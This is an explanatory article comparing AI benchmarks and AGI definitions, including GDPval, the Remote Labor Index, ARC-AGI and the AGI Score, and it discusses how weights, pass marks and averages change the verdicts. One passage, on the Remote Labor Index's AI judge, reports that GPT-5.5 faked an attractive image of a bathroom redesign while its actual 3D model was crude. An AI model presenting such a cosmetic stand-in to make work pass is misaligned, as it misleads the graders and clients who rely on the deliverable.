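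Experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified, but at work a person often has to find out what the task is. To test the effect of giving less detail, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out information such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the size of the drop can't be applied to the 38.8%.

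Graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie or 1 for a win, and defined

agreement = 1 − the difference between two graders' scores,

averaged over many pairs. The result was 71%. Two graders who flipped coins to choose a winner would reach 50%, so any single verdict is weak evidence. The overall rate is much steadier because it averages nearly two thousand verdicts.

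A second group of experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's. In about 29%, they called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% in the catastrophic category, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In the rest, nearly half, they found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of its deliverables (29% of 61%) were unfit for use. If the pass mark were "fit for use", the same work would score about 82% instead of 38.8%.

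### What the win rate is worth at work

OpenAI announced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that the best models complete these tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. This counts only the model's own running time and fees. Someone still has to read the result and redo the task if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total as

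time with AI = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time.

On the public tasks, a professional needs 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per attempt and has a win rate of 39.0% in this calculation. The professional has to redo the other 61% of tasks, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task and brings the total to about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 therefore makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast, even though the model's attempt takes roughly a hundredth of the time the professional needs. With GPT-4o, the total is 464 minutes, so the professional would finish sooner without it.

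The estimate is too pessimistic in assuming that a professional who rejects the model's attempt starts again from nothing, and too optimistic in leaving out the consequences of serious mistakes. It still shows how far GPT-5 was from the "highly autonomous" part of the charter's definition, because checking its work would take up most of the time it could save.

OpenAI didn't announce that any model had met the charter's definition. Tejal Patwardhan, who led the project, told Axios in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that the test was a key way to measure progress towards "our goal of AGI". The company pointed out that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks someone can write down.

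### The Remote Labor Index

A month later, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of whole freelance projects. They got most of the projects by paying freelancers on the job platform Upwork an average of $41 for a past piece of work. They kept 240 projects from 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each has the original brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects had taken the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and had cost a median of $200.

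One project is to make a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover the client supplies.

Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether each AI deliverable met the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

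| AI agent | Projects completed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% |

The best agent completed only two more projects than GPT-5, so the ranking means little. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked by typing commands, but 0.8% when it had to operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. Mazeika and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, o3 or Claude Opus 4.1.

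The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The low scores are still believable because many failures were obvious. Nearly 18% of the deliverables contained corrupted files, and about 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, and in some sets of architectural images the house looked different from one view to the next.

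### Why GPT-5 scored 38.8% on one test and 1.7% on the other

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Human opponent | Professional with 14 years' experience on average | Freelancer who did the original project |
| Question for the graders | Which deliverable is better? | Does it satisfy the brief as well, and would a client accept it? |
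| Time per grading | Over an hour | About 11 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

Most of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index must come from the tasks themselves, though the difference in grading probably matters somewhat. GDPval asks graders to choose between rival pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index asks whether a client would accept the AI's work. But the Remote Labor Index also requires that work to be at least as good as the freelancer's, so both scores are win-or-tie rates. The gap also remains under a lower standard. About 82% of GPT-5's work on GDPval was fit for use, whereas evaluators rejected nearly everything it produced for the freelance projects.

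Much of the freelance work depends on seeing and hearing. An agent that builds a 3D room or edits a film has to look at the result and fix any mistakes it notices. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work this way. They connected this to the weaknesses in the AGI Score, on which GPT-5 earned only 4 of 10 points for vision. The agents' few strengths were in writing reports, coding interactive charts, editing audio and generating images. Some of this work resembles the tasks in GDPval, which consists largely of work with documents.

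An agent also has more ways to fail on a whole project. If a client needs all eight parts of a project, and a model gets each part right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of its projects. These numbers are invented, and real failures tend to cluster, but a model that usually does acceptable work on single documents could still almost never finish a larger project. GDPval tasks can have several parts too, although most of the public ones ask for a single file.

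Task length alone is a poorer explanation. On GDPval, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But when the Center for AI Safety examined newer models in 2026, their success on the freelance projects did not fall as the projects took people longer. The models still could not do some jobs that people finish quickly, such as transcribing music, but they completed some coding and digital art that takes a person hours.

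Neither set of tasks is a fair sample of economically valuable work. GDPval covers nurses and police supervisors, but only through the documents they produce. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end programming, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. It also draws on Upwork, whose customers buy far more animation than the average employer does. Mazeika and colleagues are therefore generalising from freelancers when they write that most economically valuable remote work is "far beyond" the agents' capabilities, because such work includes that of salaried accountants and analysts, which is more like the tasks in GDPval.

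In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they warn that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over an entire profession.

### Scores in 2026

Both scores have risen a lot. OpenAI's ICLR 2026 poster on *GDPval* reports that the top model won or tied against industry experts roughly 74% of the time, and that several models scored above 50%. OpenAI ran the test and describes its grading method as expert comparison, but the poster's text doesn't name the top model. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for these 220 tasks in September 2025, so later models could have been trained on them.

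The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which reports Elo ratings, as used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with 1866 points, 9 more than the next model. These ratings cannot be converted directly into a win-or-tie rate against professionals.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 2 of GDPval-AA, which tests office work. That gap corresponds to Astra winning about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra had far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, even with the same harness, but that gain did not carry over to office work. Astra took 24 steps per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too soon.

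The best rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, ran the evaluations with human graders. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% as the top score in July.

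Some of this rise comes from the harness. The new agents had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Nobody has published a GPT-5 run under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement since 2025 comes from the models.

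The center also tried replacing the human graders with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human graders did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at using that kind of software.

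## Where does each model stand when the verdicts are set side by side?

Of the five most disputed models, only GPT-5 has taken all three main tests: the ARC-AGI puzzles, the cognitive battery behind the AGI Score, and the office tasks in OpenAI's GDPval.

| Model | Informal verdict | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved | AGI Score | GDPval win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | An early, incomplete AGI (Microsoft's researchers) | near 0% | 27% | untested |
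| GPT-4o | – | 5% | untested | 12.5% |
| o3 | Not AGI (Chollet, on the preview) | 75.7% and 87.5% (preview), 53% (released) | untested | 34.1% (released) |
| GPT-5 | – | 65.7% | 57% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | untested | untested | 47.6% |

The dashes mean only that these two informal verdicts were about other models. GPT-4's "near 0%" is Chollet's description in ARC Prize's article on o3, which gives no exact score. Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't seem to have an official puzzle score. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* has a copy of the leaderboard from March 2026 that lists Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.1.

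The gaps in the table limit what we can conclude from it. The puzzles and the AGI Score have two models in common, and the puzzles and GDPval have three. The AGI Score and GDPval share only GPT-5, so we can't tell whether they would rank models in the same order.

### Different systems under one name

Even a full row may describe more than one system. GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort on the puzzles and GDPval, but in "Auto" mode for the AGI Score. More effort might have raised its score for reasoning and lowered its score for speed, so it's hard to say whether the 57% would have gone up or down.

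By March 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard had 13 entries for GPT-5 and its variants, not counting later versions such as GPT-5.1. Their scores varied widely. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 at high effort solved 65.7% of the puzzles, GPT-5 Mini 54.3% and GPT-5 Nano 16.5%.

The problem is worse for o3, because the preview was tested on the puzzles in December 2024 but the public version was tested on GDPval. The preview's 87.5% on the puzzles and the public model's 34.1% on GDPval therefore describe two different systems. The Decoder cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had to cut the preview down considerably to make the chat version. OpenAI had not commented on the report. The public model scored 53% on the puzzles, but it returned answers to only 93 of the 100, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. It solved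 about 57% of those it answered.

"GPT-4" can mean the early version that Microsoft's researchers used, the public model, or the later GPT-4 Turbo. The version with an AGI Score of 27% could not process images. Vision would probably not have helped it much, because GPT-4 Turbo could process images and still scored lower than 99.9% of people on the visual part of an IQ test.

Claude Opus 4.1 was tested on GDPval through Anthropic's own app, so its 47.6% is a score for the model and the app together. A developer who used the same model without the app's file-creation feature might have got worse-looking documents.

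### The models on Google DeepMind's scale

DeepMind has not formally rated the later models. The placements in this table are inferences from the published scores, and someone else could reasonably defend different placements.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1: rough percentile among people | GDPval tasks | All cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | below the 1st | untested | Level 1 |
| GPT-4o | below the 1st | below Level 2 | Level 1 |
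| o3 | 69th (preview, 6 samples), 31st (released) | below Level 2 | Level 1 |
| GPT-5 | 53rd | below Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | untested | close to Level 2 | probably Level 1 |

The puzzles are the easiest test to translate. They need no special training, so the comparison group for Level 2 is more or less everyone. The human average and standard deviation from DeepMind's work on jaggedness give GPT-5 a score of

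z = (65.7 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 0.07,

which is almost exactly average. If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5 would be around the 53rd percentile and reach Level 2 on this one kind of task. The human average comes from a different set of puzzles, so GPT-5 could easily be on the other side of the line.

GDPval results are harder to convert into a level. If a model competed against a randomly chosen professional on every task, its chance of winning each time would be the share of professionals it outperforms, so its overall win rate would be its average percentile. A win rate near 50% wouldn't establish Level 2, because Level 2 requires a system to reach the median on most tasks and an average can't show whether it does.

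Two hypothetical models could both average 47.6%, like Claude Opus 4.1, and still be placed at different levels. One is at the 95th percentile on 40% of tasks and at the 16th on the rest, so it reaches the median on only 40% of tasks and stays at Level 1. The other is at the 55th percentile on 80% of tasks and at the 18th on the rest, so it reaches the median on 80% of tasks, which would put it at Level 2 for this kind of work.

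We can't tell from GDPval's data which of these Claude resembles more. On each task, graders compared every model's work with that of the same professional, so we don't know how the model would have done against that person's colleagues. The professionals were veterans, so GPT-5 may also be closer to the median than its 38.8% suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale, but that every model had a low win rate in some other sectors.

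The AGI Score doesn't correspond to any level. It is a sum of points for passing tests, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of people. Some parts of the score do use percentiles, but even there the same points can fit different levels. For example, GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction. It could have reached the 90th percentile on puzzles in words (Expert on DeepMind's scale) and fallen below the 50th on puzzles in pictures (below Competent), or reached the 50th on both (Competent).

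The case for Level 1 in the last column is strongest for GPT-4, because DeepMind's researchers gave that rating to similar models in 2023. For the later models, it rests mainly on DeepMind's 2026 report, in which DeepMind still considered current models not general enough for Level 2. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is consistent with this, since the scale's tasks include learning new skills.

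Even DeepMind's own placement is easy to misread. The table by Morris and colleagues lists the best language models of 2023 a second time, as "Competent Narrow AI", for the few tasks they did well. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute mentions only this narrow rating and describes the scheme as placing no current system at any level of genuine AGI.

### Which verdicts contradict each other?

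Most of the verdicts on GPT-5 are compatible, because its three scores are percentages of different things: puzzles, points and comparisons with professionals. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes "human-level AI", which it tries to measure, from "economy-level AI", which it leaves to others, and a system could reach either one without the other.

The o3 preview's high puzzle score doesn't contradict Chollet's view that it wasn't an AGI, since he didn't think passing the test amounted to reaching AGI.

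The clearest contradiction concerns GPT-4's reasoning. Microsoft's researchers thought it could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. *A Definition of AGI* calls its on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying only on learned habits, "negligible". If that is right, GPT-4 could not have been solving new problems across those four fields. Its zero for reasoning on the cognitive battery doesn't contradict the researchers by itself, because a model can have some reasoning ability and still fall short of the pass marks.

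The truth is probably somewhere between these verdicts, as Wu and colleagues' mixed results on altered tasks suggest. "Negligible" seems too harsh for a model that solved most of the altered logic problems. But nobody could rely on GPT-4 to reason about new problems when swapping the knights and bishops in chess disrupted its performance.

### Do the tests rank the models in the same order?

The tests could give the models different ratings and still rank them in the same order, just as two teachers may give the same essays very different grades but agree on which are better.

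On the few scores available, the tests rank the models in the same order. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on both the puzzles and the AGI Score. On both the puzzles and GDPval, GPT-5 came first, the released o3 second and GPT-4o third. If the orders were random, they would agree this closely 1 time in 12 (1/2 × 1/6), so the table alone is weak evidence that the tests rank models alike.

Larger collections of results suggest the same. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

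Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. A model's actual scores are usually close to the predictions.

People's scores on different mental tests also rise together, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, g, explained this. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a similar factor in language models. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. According to Krakauer, the factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores among 591 models.

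Ilić and Gignac also found a narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing. The AGI Score treats these as two separate domains.

A common factor doesn't prove that the models are intelligent in the way the word "general" suggests. A pupil can do well in every subject by having a good memory and studying hard. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their finding "achievement", because the results resembled acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of ability to reason about new problems. Chollet makes much the same distinction between skill and intelligence.

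### The same order with different gaps

Krakauer's own analysis covers 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible:

G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + w₅z₅.

Each z is a model's z-score on one benchmark, measured relative to the average model instead of the average person, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The five weights were almost equal, so G is close to a simple average. G captured 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in studies of people.

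Krakauer then rescaled G so that the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2, scored 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 100. GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o scored 86. The models rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-1, where o1 probably solved about a third of the puzzles, but the gaps between them are very different. GPT-4 was more than halfway from Llama 2 to the first reasoning models on Krakauer's scale, but only a small fraction of the way on the puzzles.

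Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, and Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover a wide range of model release dates. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds.

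Krakauer's results for shorter periods only partly fit this explanation. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the common factor captured 92% of the variation on four benchmarks, so similar age doesn't always weaken the factor. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared, it captured 64%. Reasoning models may have improved more in mathematics than in general knowledge. But this later group contained only four models, and Krakauer presents the drop as a pattern in his data that needs more evidence.

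### Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5

The order is least certain for models released at about the same time. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both came out in August 2025, and Claude led on GDPval by 8.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 has no result on the other tests in the table, so the two models can't be compared on them.

The order did change within GDPval, where GPT-5 led on plain text and Claude on other formats. Claude lost to professionals most often because it hadn't fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 at high effort lost mainly because of formatting errors. An employer who cared more about instructions than appearance might have ranked GPT-5 first on the same work.

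Other tests also provide some evidence that Claude models and OpenAI's models have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a wider range of benchmarks than Krakauer's. The general factor captured only about half of the variation. The rest included a weaker pattern, in which some models did well at multi-step computer tasks but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague to whom the analyst showed this pattern identified it as Claude.

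The five models that fitted the pattern best were all Claudes, including Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1. The five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4o. If a Claude and an OpenAI model from these groups are about equally good overall, the Claude will probably score higher on a test of computer tasks and the OpenAI model on a test of mathematics. However, the pattern was only borderline significant, and the analyst had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models.

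It may not explain Claude's lead on GDPval either. OpenAI's researchers attribute that lead partly to Claude's visual and aesthetic abilities, but Epoch AI found the Claude models relatively weak on vision. Both can be true, because designing a slide takes different skills from understanding a video.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why scores on so many tests rise together. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on them all. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on all of it at once. The analyst takes Claude's results as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step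 work and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

If the deep explanation is right, we could make a reasonable guess at the empty cells in the first table. Claude Opus 4.1 did well on GDPval, so it would probably have scored near GPT-5 on the puzzles. If the contingent explanation is right, its score would depend on how much work Anthropic had put into that kind of puzzle, and we could find out only by testing it.

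## How much of the disagreement comes from the way scores are set and combined?

The same answers can produce very different scores under different scoring rules, so testing every model on everything wouldn't settle every disagreement. The AGI Score is the clearest example. *A Definition of AGI* gives the points for every part of its test battery, so anyone can keep GPT-4's and GPT-5's results, change one scoring rule and recalculate the scores.

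The calculations below use each domain score as a percentage of its maximum, so GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning becomes 70%. GPT-4 scored zero in memory storage, reasoning, vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored zero only in memory storage.

### Weights

Someone who thinks of intelligence as what people learn at school might count only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-4 would then score 60% and GPT-5 97%. Someone who counted only the ability to remember new information would give both models 0%.

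Few people would defend either extreme. Reynolds, who objected to weighting all ten domains equally, proposed a more careful alternative:

weight = λ × link to general ability + (1 − λ) × structural importance.

The link to general ability is how closely scores in a domain track overall ability in people. Structural importance is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on that domain. Reynolds scales each to add up to 1 across the ten domains and sets λ, the weight on the human data, between 0.6 and 0.9, so those data always count for more than the judgement. His example gives 14% of the total weight to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed.

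With these weights, GPT-5 scores 64% and GPT-4 30%. This is odd, because Reynolds had complained that equal weights overrate a system that can't retain anything. In his example, he cuts the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7% and gives more weight to most of the domains where GPT-5 is strong. He calls the weights illustrative, and someone who shared his worry could choose others. If the other nine domains shared the rest equally, memory storage would need more than 21% of the total weight to bring GPT-5 below 50%.

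Merging or dropping domains also changes the weights, though less visibly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sorts the domains into "crystallized" ability (mostly acquired knowledge) and "fluid" ability (including reasoning, working memory and speed). If each group counts for half, the totals hardly change. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, makes a bigger difference. It keeps five broad domains based on the same theory of human abilities (quantitative, fluid, visual, language, and sensory and motor), but no separate domain for memory.

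| What counts | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains equally | 27% | 57% |
| Reynolds's example weights | 30% | 64% |
| Crystallized and fluid ability, half each | 27–30% | 56–57% |
| The four cognitive domains in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | about 22% | about 73% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics only | 60% | 97% |

The third row gives a range because sight and hearing can either be counted in the fluid group or left out. The fourth row is a rough translation that uses the average of knowledge, reading and writing, and hearing as the language score. If that row also included sensory and motor ability, and a model without a body scored 0 on it, the scores would fall to 17% and 59%.

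Even the amount of progress between the two models depends on the weights. The gap is 30 points with equal weights but about 50 with the weights in the fourth row.

Anyone who chooses weights after seeing the scores can largely choose the verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore gives a definition a high mark for generality only if the definition fixes its domains in advance or requires a system to handle conditions it wasn't prepared for. The paper doesn't combine its own ratings of AGI definitions into a single number, because that would hide the disagreements the ratings are meant to show.

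### Pass marks

If a model must pass most of the ten domains (at least six) to count as general, whether it qualifies depends on the pass mark.

| Pass mark in each domain | Domains GPT-4 passes | Domains GPT-5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 70% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5 counts as general with a pass mark of 40%, but not with one of 50%. At 20%, even GPT-4 counts as general. Under the majority rule in DeepMind's scale, a model's classification could also change with the choice of cutoff.

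A small change in one score can reverse the result for a model near the threshold. The first version of *A Definition of AGI* listed 5 points for GPT-5's working memory, which would have given it 50% in six domains, enough to pass. The correction to 4 lowered its total by only one point but left it short of passing.

Pass marks also affect the scores within each domain. The battery has 47 parts, such as deduction and reading speed. GPT-5 got full marks on 21, partial marks on 8 and none on the other 18. Without partial credit, GPT-5 would score 42% and GPT-4 18%. If models got full marks for every part on which they earned at least one point, GPT-5 would score 70% and GPT-4 34%. The difference of 28 percentage points between GPT-5's two scores is almost as large as the gap between the two models on the published scale.

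### Averages that penalise weakness

The AGI Score is an ordinary average of the ten domain percentages, so a strong domain makes up for a weak one point for point. Other averages allow less of this. Most of the ones people have proposed belong to a family called generalised means. To calculate one for n scores, raise each score to a power p, take the ordinary average of the results, and then undo the power:

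M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average (arithmetic mean). The formula doesn't work when p is 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for each score s. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

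The lower p is, the more a weak score pulls down the result. A system that scored 90 and 10 in two domains would get a lower result each time p was reduced, while one that scored 50 in both would always get 50.

| Rule | p | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 50 | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
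| Minimum | −∞ | 10 | 0% | 0% |

Both models get 0% under the last three rules because both score zero on memory storage. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together, so a single zero makes it zero whatever the other nine are. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, and by convention it is also zero. These rules can't distinguish GPT-5, which has one zero, from GPT-4, which has four.

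### Fourati's coherence measure

Fares Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, proposed a compromise in October 2025. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* takes the average of M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

A system with the same score in every domain loses no points, because M(p) is the same for every p. When scores are more uneven, M(p) drops faster as p falls, and the coherence score is lower. Fourati calculated coherence scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

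To keep the zeros from making the whole score zero, he replaced each one with one millionth of full marks. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is 0%. He used the profile behind the original 58%. With the corrected profile, the geometric mean is about 15% and the coherence score about 23%.

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but the battery is far less sensitive than that. It awards whole points, so a model with a little memory and a model with none would both get zero. GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36% with a floor of 1% instead, and about 22% with no floor.

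The measure is also very sensitive to improvement in the weakest domain. Fourati imagined a "GPT-6" that scored 30% in memory storage and matched GPT-5 in everything else. Its AGI Score would be 60%, only 3 points above GPT-5's, but its coherence score would be about 54%, compared with 23% for GPT-5. A developer who wanted a higher coherence score would work on memory first. That may be sensible, but the increase in the score would greatly overstate how much the model had improved.

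Fourati argues that his result is more realistic than the simple average because GPT-5 also scored low on difficult reasoning tests. It solved about 10% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at high effort, which is closer to his 24% than to the simple average of 58%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and there is no reason for it to match an average of ten abilities. GPT-5 solved 65.7% of the earlier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which by the same reasoning would favour the simple average.

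Fourati also applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as science, coding and video. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a coherence score of 67%, only 5 points below its arithmetic mean of 72%, whereas GPT-5 lost more than 30 points on the cognitive battery. Gemini had some low scores but no zeros. None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model can remember something in a later session, and the measure can penalise only weaknesses that show up in the tests. Fourati himself warns that no percentage can represent progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

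### May a strength make up for a weakness?

The choice between these averages depends on whether a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. Fourati argues that in a generally intelligent system it can't, at least not fully, because reasoning depends on working memory, learning depends on long-term memory, and many engineered systems are limited by their weakest component. He also cites psychological research finding that people with extremely uneven abilities tend to have trouble functioning.

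Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree with much of this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, and call several parts of today's AI engine "highly defective". Taken literally, the analogy would mean scoring each model by its weakest domain, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 0%. They chose a sum for convenience, and accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could be misleading, for example by hiding a critical failure.

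"A Definition of AGI" gives the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage. If the system had full marks in the other nine domains, its coherence score would be about 38%, its geometric mean with Fourati's floor about 25%, and its minimum 0%. A score of 90% seems too high for a system that can't learn anything new.

But a deaf person who earned full marks in everything except hearing would get exactly the same four scores, because these formulas treat all ten domains alike. For her, 90% seems much more reasonable than 38%, let alone 0%. We react differently to the two cases because we believe memory is essential to general intelligence and hearing isn't. No average reflects that belief unless an examiner builds it in, for example by making memory compulsory.

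Evidence from people doesn't settle the question either. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and Fourati takes this to mean that abilities reinforce one another. They may well, but the correlation shows only that very uneven profiles are uncommon in people, not how well an uneven system would work. Ordinary IQ tests also add up scores from different parts, so a person with a good vocabulary can make up for slow arithmetic.

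Whether a weakness matters also depends on the job. A translator hired for one contract can forget it by the next day with little harm to the employer, but an assistant hired for a year must remember what happened last week, and excellent mathematics won't make up for a poor memory.

Reynolds suggests settling part of the argument by testing a model with all its tools, then with worse ones, and then with none. He accepts that notebooks and calculators make people more capable, and would allow a model similar help if it could cope without it. In his invented example, one model's retrieval score falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, so the tools were adding to a real ability. Another's falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, so the tools were mostly making up for an ability it lacked. As a rule of thumb, he treats a drop of less than 20 points at each step as acceptable and a drop of more than 30 as a bad sign.

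Reynolds's test is a useful way to measure how much a model depends on its tools, but it doesn't show that this dependence is a defect. A very short-sighted person might read 80% of a page with glasses and 20% without them. She would fail the test, although nobody would call her ability to read with glasses fake.

### Different people and different conditions

The choice of comparison group can change a verdict even when the score stays the same. GPT-4's reported bar exam score put it at about the 90th percentile of February candidates but slightly below the 50th among candidates who had passed. Well-educated adults would probably be easier to beat than either group, because most have never studied law. A definition that requires a system to be "better than a human" doesn't specify which group to compare it with.

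The choice of comparison group matters much less for abilities that nearly everyone has. Lawyers, graduates and the average adult can all remember the gist of yesterday's conversation, so a model that can't do this falls short of every group. Comparing GPT-5 with a representative sample of adults, as Burnell and colleagues would, might improve its standing in law or mathematics but wouldn't improve it in memory.

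Changing the test conditions is different from the other choices, because the model has to take the test again and may give different answers. Tools, extra attempts and extra spending can each raise a score:

- **Tools:** GPT-5 earned none of the 4 points for avoiding invented answers. If a web search brought its rate of false answers below the 5% limit, and the examiner allowed the search, its AGI Score would rise from 57% to 61%.
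- **Attempts:** The o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle to 87.5% with 1,024.
- **Spending:** On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored about 10% at high effort, while GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version that uses more computing power per question, scored about 18%, according to the figures Fourati cites.

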